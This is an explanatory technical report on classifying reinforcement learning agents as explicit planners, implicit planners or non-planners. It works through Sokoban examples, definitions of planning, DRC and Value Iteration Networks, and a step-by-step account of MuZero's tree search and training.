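# Explicit planners, implicit planners and non-planners: classifying reinforcement learning agents by how they are trained

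## How a reinforcement learning agent chooses actions, and what counts as planning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. It receives numerical rewards for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Agents play games, move robot arms and drive cars. Some work out the consequences of a move before making it, roughly as a chess player does. Others react only to what is in front of them, and for a few it is hard to tell which they are doing. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) sorts agents into explicit planners, implicit planners and non-planners according to the algorithm that trained them. How well this works depends a lot on what "planning" means, and researchers use the word in more than one way.

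### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, such as the position in a board game, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns the next state $s_{t+1}$ and a reward $r_t$. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

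What the agent should maximise is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write this total, the discounted return, as

$$J_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

where $K$ is the length of the sequence and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives five steps from now is worth $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, today.

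The return describes one particular run. To compare actions, the agent needs the return that it can expect on average, and this is the action-value function:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\big[\, J_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\big]$$

In words: start in state $s$, take action $a$, follow the policy $\pi$ from then on, and average the discounted return over everything that might happen. Averaging $Q$ over the actions that the policy would choose gives the value of the state itself. The same quantity also has a recursive form, the Bellman equation:

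$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so an algorithm can pass information about a distant reward backwards one step at a time.

An agent that had the exact $Q$ values of the best possible policy would never need to look ahead. It could simply choose the action with the highest value, because the values would already account for later rewards. If agents need to plan, it is because their estimates of these values are imperfect.

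### Sokoban

Much of the research on planning in agents uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can push a box but never pull it, and can push only one at a time. Here is a very small level, with A for the agent, B for the box, T for the target, # for a wall and a dot for empty floor:

```
# # # # #
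# . . T #
# A B . #
# . . # #
# # # # #
```

The box must move one square up and one square right. The agent is already standing to its left, so one step right pushes the box to the square directly below the target. This brings the box closer to the target but makes the level unsolvable, because the box now has walls to its right and below it. The agent would have to stand where the lower wall is to push the box up, and where the right-hand wall is to push it left, so the box is stuck.

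The solution takes six moves: down, right, up (which pushes the box up), left, up, right (which pushes it onto the target). The first two moves don't touch the box. If the reward is 1 for getting the box onto the target and 0 for everything else, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and perfect play after the first move, the action values in the starting position are about 0.59 for down, 0.53 for left (the agent bumps into the wall and wastes a move), 0.48 for up, and 0 for right (the fatal push). All four actions bring an immediate reward of 0, so their values differ only because of what can happen afterwards. Measuring the box's distance from the target doesn't help either, since the fatal push and the correct first push both reduce it from two squares to one.

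Avoiding a single corner trap is weak evidence of planning, because an agent could learn "box in a corner, no target there" as a visual pattern to avoid, without simulating anything. The levels that Chung and colleagues use have four boxes and four targets, so a push that is harmless by itself can block the route that another box needs a dozen moves later. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the game, cites a 1997 proof by Culberson that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that solves every level quickly. The proof concerns levels of unlimited size, so it does not show that any given small level is hard, but it does make it unlikely that a simple trick solves every level.

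An agent cannot memorise every level because there are too many. In an open room of eight by eight squares, there are roughly 310 billion ways to place four boxes and four targets on separate squares, before anyone adds inner walls or decides where the agent starts. This figure is only a rough guide, since many of the placements are unsolvable, but it is more than ten thousand times the 25 million steps of experience on which Chung and colleagues trained each of their agents. Experimenters can therefore always test an agent on levels it has not seen, and an agent that does well on them must have learned something more general than a list of solutions.

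Sokoban is also a simple test bed for planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the game is discrete, deterministic and fully observable: there are finitely many distinct moves, each has one certain outcome, and the agent sees the whole board. Under these conditions, which don't hold when driving a car, planning with a perfect model of the game is just a search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

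### With a model and without one

OpenAI's *Part 2*, a chapter of a 2018 introduction to the field, defines an environment model as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. Moerland and colleagues define it by the access it gives. With a model, an agent can query the consequences of any action in any state, in any order, and return to the same state as often as it likes. They call this reversible access. In the level above, an agent with a model can simulate the push to the right, find that the box is stuck in every continuation, return to the starting position and simulate a step down instead, all without moving the real box.

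Without a model, the agent's access to the environment is irreversible, meaning that each action has to start from the state the last one produced. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it has lost the level. It can often restart from an initial position, but it cannot take back a single move. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, drew the same contrast earlier, likening reversible access to how people plan in their minds and irreversible access to how they act in the real world.

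Model-free reinforcement learning is learning under the second condition. A classic method is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of $Q$ and corrects it after each real step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, built from the reward that actually came and the best value available in the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. Say that all estimates start at zero and the agent happens to solve the small level by the six moves given above. Only the last push gains value from this first success, since only that push brought a reward. If the agent repeats the same six moves, the second success raises the value of the fifth move, and so on backwards. The opening step down gains value only with the sixth success. (Practical algorithms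 have ways to speed this up, but each of them still has to get its information from real steps.)

Moerland and colleagues distinguish descriptive models, which give the probability of every possible next state, from generative models, which give only a sample. The difference hardly matters in Sokoban, where every move has a single outcome and one sample is enough to show it. It matters more whether the agent is given a model or has to learn one. The rules of chess are a perfect model, and a programmer can write them down. Without such rules, the agent has to learn an approximation from experience, called a world model, which may be wrong. According to OpenAI, the main danger is that the agent can exploit the model's errors, so that it does well in the learned model but badly, sometimes terribly, in the real environment. For example, if a world model wrongly let boxes slide out of corners,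 a Sokoban agent could push a box into a corner and leave it stuck there. But a good model can greatly reduce the amount of real experience the agent needs to learn.

### Two definitions of planning

Under the broader of the two standard definitions, planning is any computational process that uses a model to create or improve a policy. The definition comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, and McGill University's course slides *Model-Based RL* (2026) repeat it. It covers computation done at any time, whether the result is an entire policy or a better choice in a single position.

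Moerland and colleagues want a definition that separates planning from reinforcement learning, and for this they add a second question: what does the algorithm keep? A local solution covers only some states, typically those around the current one, and the algorithm throws it away after use. A global solution is a lasting store of values or action choices for all states, such as a trained policy network. Planning, for them, uses a model and stores only a local solution. Reinforcement learning stores a global one, with a model or without. Their scheme comes out as follows, with an example added for each row:

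| | Uses a model | Stores a global solution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | yes | no | a tree search that starts afresh in every state |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | no | yes | Q-learning |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | yes | yes | AlphaZero |

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, shows why Moerland and colleagues needed the third row. It searches through future positions using the known rules, which would make it a planner, but it also trains a network that evaluates any position, which would make it a learner. The same is true of value iteration, an older method that sweeps through all states and applies the Bellman equation to each in turn. Moerland and colleagues classify both as model-based reinforcement learning because both produce a global solution.

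Both plan, without qualification, under Sutton and Barto's definition. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because one definition describes a process and the other a class of algorithms. Moerland and colleagues would not deny that AlphaZero contains a planning step. Both definitions require a model, but neither requires that a programmer put it there. If a network learned something that worked as a model through model-free training, and used it to compare possible futures, one could fairly argue that it plans, and reading the training code would not settle whether it does.

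### Planning now or planning beforehand

An agent with a model can use it at two different times. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes decision-time planning as a computation that outputs a single action for the current state. The agent unrolls the model forward from that state, compares the predicted outcomes, and acts. In model-predictive control, for example, the agent computes the best sequence of actions over a fixed window at each step, carries out the first, discards the rest, and computes a new sequence from the next state. In the small Sokoban level, it would find the six-move solution, step down, and then search again.

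In background planning, the agent uses its model to improve its stored estimates for any state, then consults those estimates to act. If the Q-learning agent from before has a model, it can plan this way between real moves. It picks a position it remembers, simulates a move and applies the same update to the simulated result, as Sutton's Dyna algorithm does. After enough simulated updates, the value of the last push spreads back to the opening step down, even if the agent has solved the real level only once. When it next faces the opening position, it looks up four stored estimates and moves without searching, so it responds quickly.

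The timing of planning affects how much a faulty model can harm learning. Alver and Precup note that in pure decision-time planning, simulated experience only helps to select an action, and the agent learns its value estimates from real experience alone. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to update those estimates. If the estimates are stored in a neural network, bad simulations from an early, inaccurate model can do lasting damage to learning. Alver and Precup argue on theoretical grounds that the simplest table-based versions of the two methods should perform equally well once their models are good enough. In their experiments with neural networks, decision-time planning performed as well as background planning or better.

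Many systems plan both to choose their next action and to improve their stored policy. AlphaZero searches before each move, then trains its network towards the result of the search, so the search also improves the stored policy. Alver and Precup adopt the sensible convention of counting any algorithm that does some planning when it acts as a decision-time planner. Chung and colleagues use "planning" for interaction with a simulator or world model that informs the selection of subsequent actions. This reads most naturally as decision-time planning, which is narrower than Sutton and Barto's definition. An agent that practised inside a learned model and then acted from its trained policy alone would clearly have planned under Sutton and Barto's definition, but only arguably under Chung and colleagues'.

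## The three categories and the rule that sorts agents into them

Chung and colleagues sort each agent "based on the RL algorithm by which it is trained". An explicit planning agent explicitly uses a simulator or a world model to plan. An implicit planning agent has no learned world model or explicit planning algorithm but still shows planning-like behaviour. A non-planning agent also lacks both and shows no planning-like behaviour.

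Four agents represent the three categories. The explicit planners are MuZero, which searches a learned model with a fixed search algorithm, and Thinker, which has to learn how to search its model. The implicit planner is DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that does several rounds of computation before each move. The non-planner is named after its training algorithm, IMPALA, a widely used form of actor-critic training. This model-free method adjusts a policy using a learned estimate of future reward.

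Chung and colleagues do not separately define "planning-like behaviour". They give one example, that DRC agents perform better with more computation, and add that non-planners typically do poorly in domains that call for planning, but they set no threshold for either. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), who introduced DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, were more specific. They looked for three signs: the agent generalises to new situations, learns from fairly little data, and makes good use of extra thinking time.

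### The rule as two questions

The three definitions come down to two questions:

1. Does the agent use a simulator or a world model to choose its actions? If so, it is an explicit planner.
2. If not, does the trained agent show planning-like behaviour? If so, it is an implicit planner, and otherwise a non-planner.

The words "to choose its actions" matter because having a world model somewhere in the system doesn't determine an agent's category. Chung and colleagues train a world model alongside each of their agents, including DRC and IMPALA, but those two don't use theirs. Only a separate program that tries to predict the agent's behaviour does. When Chung and colleagues made the world models much smaller, DRC and IMPALA did about as well at Sokoban as before.

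Reading the code is usually enough to answer the question about the model, but the question about behaviour requires running the trained agent, because an untrained DRC network shows no foresight, whatever its design.

| Agent | Training algorithm | Network | World model | Search | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero's own model-based algorithm | Thinker's "dual network", a pair of recurrent networks | learned | Monte Carlo Tree Search, 100 simulations per search | explicit planner |
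| Thinker | IMPALA's actor-critic, on an environment with a world model attached | a recurrent network for the search statistics, a convolutional one for the model's hidden state | learned, same design | learned by the agent, 19 simulated steps per move | explicit planner |
| DRC | IMPALA's actor-critic | three recurrent convolutional layers, run three times per move | none | none | implicit planner |
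| IMPALA | IMPALA's actor-critic | a deep convolutional network without memory | none | none | non-planner |

Chung and colleagues modified the MuZero in this table, giving it the same kind of world model as Thinker so that differences between the agents would not come from their models.

### One training algorithm in all three categories

The learning algorithm (the table's second column) cannot be what separates the implicit planner, DRC, from the non-planner, IMPALA (last column), because both use the same one. Guez and colleagues trained DRC with IMPALA's algorithm, including V-trace, which corrects for experience gathered by an outdated copy of the policy. Chung and colleagues also cite the IMPALA paper for how DRC learns.

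In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) used IMPALA's algorithm for all their experiments but changed the environment, adding a world model and extra actions for querying it. They count this as an advantage of the method, since any model-free algorithm becomes model-based when it runs on the extended environment. One algorithm can therefore produce agents of all three categories. Two algorithms can also train the same kind of agent, as Guez and colleagues report that DRC also trains effectively with A3C, an older actor-critic algorithm.

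On a more generous reading, "algorithm" means the whole training recipe, including the network and any attached model. Thinker is then easy to classify, because the agent queries a world model before it moves, and this is part of the recipe. DRC and IMPALA also have different recipes, since their networks differ, but we still can't tell from the recipes which of the two will behave as if it plans. Guez and colleagues deliberately gave DRC no planning structure, and they had to test the trained agents to find out whether they behaved that way.

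An agent's category can also depend on how long it is trained. Guez and colleagues compared DRC on Sokoban with a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers and no memory. After 20 million steps, DRC solved 80% of the test levels and the ResNet solved 14%. After a billion steps, they solved 99% and 96%. Chung and colleagues trained their agents for 25 million steps, when such a gap is still wide. If non-planners are identified by poor performance in planning domains, the ResNet would be hard to classify as one after a billion steps.

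Testing whether an agent benefits from extra thinking time gives a different result. A network without memory computes the same output each time it sees the same board, so holding the agent still for a few moves cannot help it, and the ResNet counts as a non-planner by this test however well it plays. But *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports preliminary evidence of planning inside a ResNet after 250 million steps of IMPALA training, with plans that seem to form from one layer to the next. The rule doesn't specify which sign of planning to use, so an agent's category can depend on that choice.

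### Do implicit planners plan?

Chung and colleagues define planning as requiring a simulator or a world model, and implicit planning agents have neither. On a strict reading of this definition, implicit planners do not plan, despite their name. The phrase "planning-like" avoids an outright contradiction but does not specify how the behaviour resembles planning.

DRC may have learned something that works as a world model, but then it would no longer fit the definition of its own category. In the earlier paper, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger came close to suggesting that DRC had learned such a model when they contrasted Thinker's visible plans with a network that "internalizes the model and plans in a black box fashion", citing the DRC paper.

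There are two ways to repair the definitions. One is to read "no world model" as "no built-in world model", meaning that the designers included no component to predict the environment. The other is to loosen the definition of planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, co-authored by Chung and Krueger, does this by saying that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. How it makes the predictions doesn't matter. Under this definition, DRC could turn out to be a planner in the full sense.

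Both repairs are compatible with the purpose of the categories, which Chung and colleagues present as useful for investigating how predictable agents are, not as a theory of planning. An explicit planner's plan is a list of simulated moves, which a person can usually read. An implicit planner's plan, if there is one, is in hidden activations that nobody designed to be readable. A non-planner has no plan, and its activations may be little more than a compact description of the current board. Chung and colleagues therefore hypothesize that an observer with access to an agent's internal computations should learn most about its next moves from an explicit planner and least from a non-planner.

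This is a good defence of the distinction but a weaker defence of the rule. Someone who has to predict an agent's behaviour benefits from knowing in advance whether there will be simulated moves to read, and the agent's design shows this. Telling implicit planners from non-planners, however, requires studying the agents first. Chung and colleagues' results also separate explicit planners from the other two categories far more clearly than they separate DRC from IMPALA.

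### The survey behind the distinction

Chung and colleagues say they adopted the distinction from earlier work, citing *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, the survey by Moerland and colleagues. The survey contrasts "explicit" with "implicit", but it draws the line in a different place and does not divide agents into three categories.

Moerland and colleagues call a method explicit if researchers design each part by hand: how the agent learns a model, how it plans with the model, and how the plan affects its actions. In implicit model-based reinforcement learning, researchers put one or more of these parts inside a network and train the whole system to produce a correct value or a good action. The model, the planning, or both can be implicit. Planning is implicit when the network's own computation includes some form of policy improvement, a step that compares possible actions and shifts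 the choice towards the better ones.

MuZero shows how the two dimensions come apart. Moerland and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on implicit methods because of its model, which is value-equivalent: it learns to predict rewards and values correctly, and need not predict the states themselves. But they list its planning as explicit, since the tree search is a fixed, handwritten procedure. On the planning, then, they agree with Chung and colleagues. (The version of MuZero that Chung and colleagues trained is further from the implicit end, because its substitute model does learn to predict what the board will look like.)

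In the overview table of implicit methods in their survey, Moerland and colleagues credit DRC with a learned value-equivalent model, whereas Chung and colleagues say it has no learned world model at all. Moerland and colleagues are more cautious in the survey's text, where they describe DRC as a network without any internal structure for planning, which has to approximate both a suitable model and a suitable planning procedure by itself. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a model. Moerland and colleagues count anything in the network that functions as one, while Chung and colleagues count only a component trained to be one. Neither group had examined the inside of the network to see whether any part of it functions as a model.

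Two other agents make the difference clearer. Imagination-Augmented Agents (I2A) learn a world model and then learn how to combine the rollouts (simulated futures) it produces. MCTSNet replaces parts of Monte Carlo Tree Search with neural networks and runs them on a known model. Chung and colleagues do not classify either agent, so the last column below is based on applying the two questions to each.

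| Agent | Moerland and colleagues | *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* | The two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | value-equivalent model, explicit planning | explicit world model, handcrafted search | explicit planner |
| I2A | state-predicting model, implicit planning | explicit world model, partly learned search | explicit planner |
| MCTSNet | known model, implicit planning | explicit world model, partly learned search | explicit planner |
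| DRC | value-equivalent model, implicit planning | no explicit world model, no explicit search | implicit planner |

Moerland and colleagues group I2A, MCTSNet and DRC together because all three learn how to plan. The other two schemes separate DRC because it is the only one of the three without a separate model. Moerland and colleagues might well have put Thinker, which is newer than their survey, with I2A under implicit planning, since Thinker's agent also learns what to do with simulated futures. The fit would be imperfect because Thinker's world model is a tool outside the agent, and the agent's choices are not trained through it.

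Chung and colleagues' distinction is better than the survey's for predicting behaviour. I2A produces rollouts that an observer could inspect, and it makes little difference to the observer whether a programmer or a training process decided how to use them. DRC produces nothing comparable to inspect. Still, it is a stretch to attribute the distinction to the survey, which would have separated some of the explicit planners from the rest.

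### An older meaning of "implicit planning"

The survey's usage was common at the time. Guez and colleagues describe a family of agents that learn to plan "implicitly", through model-free training alone, because their designers built the structure of a planning algorithm into their networks.

Value Iteration Networks, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016, copy value iteration, whose repeated sweeps through all states follow this formula:

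$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

Here $V_k(s)$ is the estimate for state $s$ after $k$ sweeps, and the other symbols are as before. In a maze where the agent only walks around, each square is a state, so the estimates form a map with one number per square. The formula computes each square's new value from the values around it, which a convolutional layer can do. The network's layer computes the bracket for all squares at once, with one output map per action and learned weights in place of the transition probabilities $T$. The network then takes the largest value across the actions at each square to get the next map. It repeats this process a fixed number of times, then uses the values around the agent to choose a move.

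In a corridor with a reward of 1 for stepping onto the last square and $\gamma = 0.9$, a network with the right weights gives the square next to the goal a value of 1 on the first sweep and leaves the others at 0. The second sweep gives the next square along a value of 0.9, and the third gives the one after that 0.81. If the agent starts four squares from the goal, its square still has a value of 0 after three sweeps. The number of sweeps therefore limits how far ahead the network can plan. The network is not given the effects of the moves, and training has to find suitable weights from whether its final actions or values are right.

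TreeQN, by Gregory Farquhar and colleagues, is a network structured like a search tree. Like an ordinary value network, it takes in a state and outputs a value for each action. To compute these values, it predicts the result of every action, then the result of every action after that, down to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of two, it predicts 4 + 16 = 20 states, which it represents in its own internal code rather than as pictures of the board. Another part of the network combines the predictions into values for the four initial actions. Training shapes both the predictions and how the network combines them, whereas a Value Iteration Network has its planning steps fixed in advance and learns only the model.

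An architecture shaped like a planner helps when it suits the task. Guez and colleagues trained several networks to navigate around obstacles on a 32 by 32 grid. After a million steps, the Value Iteration Network solved 80% of the mazes, DRC 30% and a plain convolutional network 3%. After ten million, DRC solved 99% and the Value Iteration Network 97%. On Sokoban, however, the plain convolutional network solved 92% of the test levels after a billion steps, compared with 56% for the Value Iteration Network and 57% for ATreeC, a variant of TreeQN with actor-critic training.

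The Value Iteration Network probably did poorly partly because a Sokoban state includes the positions of all the boxes, so a map with one value per square does not cover the possible states. Guez and colleagues adapted the network to the game, but they also invented the winning design, and specialists in the older designs might have got better results from them. Even so, the figures show that planning structure in a network does not guarantee that it will do well in a domain that requires planning.

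*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (Deac, Veličković and Milinković, 2021) still uses the older meaning, describing implicit planning as a technique for combining learned world models with model-free training. Its network, XLVIN, stays close to value iteration but computes on long vectors that represent states, because Deac and colleagues found that earlier designs lost too much information. An implicit planner in this sense must have a learned world model, which Chung and colleagues' definition rules out.

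The DRC paper draws on both meanings. Guez and colleagues begin with planner-shaped networks, then ask whether a network without that shape can plan implicitly. More recent authors have tended to keep only the second meaning. One example is *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle mentions implicit planning by model-free agents.

From here on, this report uses "implicit planning" only in its newer sense, to mean planning-like behaviour in an agent whose designers built in neither a world model nor a planning algorithm. This excludes TreeQN, which chooses its actions by comparing predicted futures and so counts as an explicit planner. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger also group it with the handcrafted planners. They place Value Iteration Networks beside DRC, as model-free agents with special architectures, but this is harder to accept under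 the newer meaning, because Value Iteration Networks have a planning algorithm built into their layers.

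## Explicit planning with a fixed search algorithm: MuZero

MuZero combines a network trained to predict what follows from an action with a handwritten search procedure that queries this network before every move. DRC and IMPALA have neither. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Its search procedure, Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS), builds a tree of simulated futures and runs most of its simulations along the promising branches. Training changes only the network's predictions, which determine which branches the fixed procedure explores.

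### One decision, step by step

The network has three parts. The representation function $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that becomes the root of the tree. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value, which is an estimate of the discounted return from there on:

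$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The superscripts count imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the hidden state after three simulated actions, none of which the agent has taken yet.

MuZero then runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games in the original experiments. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. At every node, it follows the action with the highest score under a formula called pUCT. Suppose that $n$ simulations have already continued from this node, $n_a$ of them through action $a$. The score of $a$ is

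$$Q_a + C(n)\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}, \qquad \text{where } C(n) = c_1 + \log\frac{n+c_2+1}{c_2}$$

$Q_a$ is the average return of the simulations that have gone through action $a$, so this term favours actions that have done well so far. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has not explored much. $P_a$ is the prior probability, which the network gave the action before any search. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the action, because $n_a$ rises, and grows slowly while the search tries other actions, because only $n$ rises.

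The constants $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$ set how much the bonus counts relative to $Q$. The logarithm hardly matters in practice, because even after 800 visits it raises $C(n)$ only from 1.25 to 1.29. In a game with scores in the thousands, the bonus would be negligible next to the raw $Q$ values, so MuZero first rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree.

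A simulation stops moving down the tree when it selects an action that no earlier simulation has tried from that node. The dynamics function predicts the reward and the next hidden state, the prediction function adds a prior and a value, and the search stores these predictions in a new leaf node. Older versions of MCTS estimated a leaf's value by playing random moves from it, but MuZero uses the network's value prediction instead (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*). Each simulation thus needs only one call to $g$ and one to $f$.

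The search then passes the result back up the path. If the leaf is at depth $l$, the action taken at depth $k$ receives the return

$$G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma r^{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k-1} r^{l} + \gamma^{l-k} v^l$$

which is the sum of the predicted rewards along the rest of the path plus the leaf's value, all suitably discounted. The search averages this return into $Q$ for that action and adds one to its visit count.

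After the last simulation, MuZero chooses its real action using the visit counts at the root. The probability of each action is proportional to $n_a^{1/T}$, where $n_a$ is the action's visit count and $T$ is the temperature. When $T = 1$, each action's probability is its share of the visits. Lower temperatures concentrate the choice on the most visited action. Visit counts are more reliable than $Q$ because a single lucky simulation can give an action a high average, but an action collects many visits only if its average stays high. The agent then takes the action, observes the result and starts a new search.

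### Ten simulations in the small Sokoban level

In the small Sokoban level used earlier, the push to the right makes the puzzle unsolvable and has a true value of 0, while the step down begins the solution and has a true value of 0.59 with $\gamma = 0.9$. This example ignores the other two moves and assumes that the network's prior wrongly favors the push, giving it a probability of 0.7 and the step down 0.3, perhaps because pushing a box closer to its target is usually a good idea. It also assumes that the network's values are correct and that every simulation starting with the step down continues along the solution.

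A simulation that ends right after the step down reaches a leaf with a value of $0.9^4$, or 0.656, since the reward is five moves away. Discounting this by one step gives 0.59. A simulation one move deeper reaches a leaf with a value of 0.729, and discounting it by two steps also gives 0.59. Every simulation through the push returns 0. The example omits the rescaling of $Q$, which would only widen the gap between the moves.

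| Simulation | Score of right | Score of down | Action followed | Visits so far (right, down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | right | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.53 | down | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.92 | down | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.84 | down | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | down | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.77 | down | 2, 5 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.76 | right | 3, 5 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.77 | down | 3, 6 |
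| 10 | 0.66 | 0.75 | down | 3, 7 |

Before the first simulation, $n$ is 0, so both moves score 0 regardless of their priors. The example breaks the tie in favour of the move with the higher prior. In the second simulation, the search chooses the push only because of its prior. By the third, the push's bonus has shrunk enough for the search to try the step down, which returns 0.59. In the fourth, the step down scores $0.59 + 1.25 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{3}/2$, or 0.92, while the push's score consists only of its bonus.

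The eighth simulation tries the push again, even though both earlier attempts returned 0, because its bonus grew while the search was trying the other move. This growing bonus keeps MCTS from permanently abandoning a move after a few bad results. The push ends with 3 visits and the other move with 7, the reverse of the prior. At a temperature of 1, the agent would still make the fatal push 30% of the time. At 0.25, the setting Schrittwieser and colleagues used for the last quarter of Atari training, it would do so about 3% of the time.

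### Training on the results of the search

The search's visit counts also become training data. MuZero stores every game it plays, including the actions, the rewards and the visit distribution from each search. To train, it takes a position from a stored game, encodes the observations and feeds the actions that the agent really took into the dynamics function, one after another, for $K = 5$ steps. At each step, it compares the network's three predictions with three targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues add up the errors over all steps:

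$$\text{total error} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(E^{\text{reward}}_k + E^{\text{value}}_k + E^{\text{policy}}_k\big) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward error compares the predicted reward with the real one. The value error compares the predicted value with a target. In board games, the target is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards plus the search's value estimate for the position ten steps later. The policy error compares the network's policy with the search's visit distribution, and the last term penalises large network weights $\theta$. Training adjusts all three parts of the network together, so an error in the value predicted three steps ahead can change how the network encodes the first observation.

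In the Sokoban example, the policy target would be 0.3 for the push and 0.7 for the step down. The network's cross-entropy error is currently 0.95, and the minimum for this target is 0.61, reached when its prior matches the visits. If training got it there, the next search in this position would start from a prior that favours the right move, and its visits would favour that move even more strongly.

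*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still describes MuZero as planning at decision time with a search that also supplies the training targets. Removing the search when the agent acts therefore does not remove its effect on training.

### Playing without the rules

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, runs almost the same search but is given the rules of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses of these rules: computing the next position, excluding illegal moves throughout the tree, and stopping a simulation when the game is over. MuZero replaces the first with its dynamics function. It excludes illegal moves only at the root, where it can query the real environment for the available moves. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the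 end of a game, because the network is trained to keep predicting the same value there.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though it had to learn the rules and used a smaller network, with 16 residual blocks per evaluation instead of 20. The learned model also worked well in much longer searches than those used in training. In Go, MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but it still played about as well as AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator, when both searched for up to ten seconds.

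### What the hidden states mean

MuZero's model is value-equivalent, so its hidden states need only support predictions of rewards, values and policies. No term in the training error compares a hidden state with a real position. Trying to follow MuZero's planning by decoding each hidden state in the search tree into a picture of the board may therefore fail.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made the term precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which takes any function $v$ that assigns numbers to states and looks one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

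$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets. A model may get the next state completely wrong as long as the error doesn't affect these results.

The Sokoban level has a simple example. After the fatal push, the agent can still walk to any of seven squares, which makes seven different positions. All of them are worth 0 and none leads to a reward. A model could represent all seven with a single hidden state and still predict every reward and value correctly, but nobody could tell from that state where the agent is standing. (MuZero also has to predict the search's visit distribution, which might keep some of the positions apart.)

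The larger the sets of policies and functions, the less freedom the model has. For a problem with known rewards, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Grimm and colleagues prove that $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of possible transition models with a dimension of at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

With 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 free dimensions. Requiring value equivalence for four policies and 50 functions leaves at most 20,000. With 100 functions, none are left, so only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero may outperform earlier value-equivalent agents because its training covers many policies and functions. Training on many policies and functions still doesn't force the model to describe the real environment.

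This kind of model also depends on having rewards to predict. If an agent never finds a reward, a model that always predicts 0 fits its experience perfectly. That may have contributed to MuZero's score of 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which human testers averaged 4,753 points.

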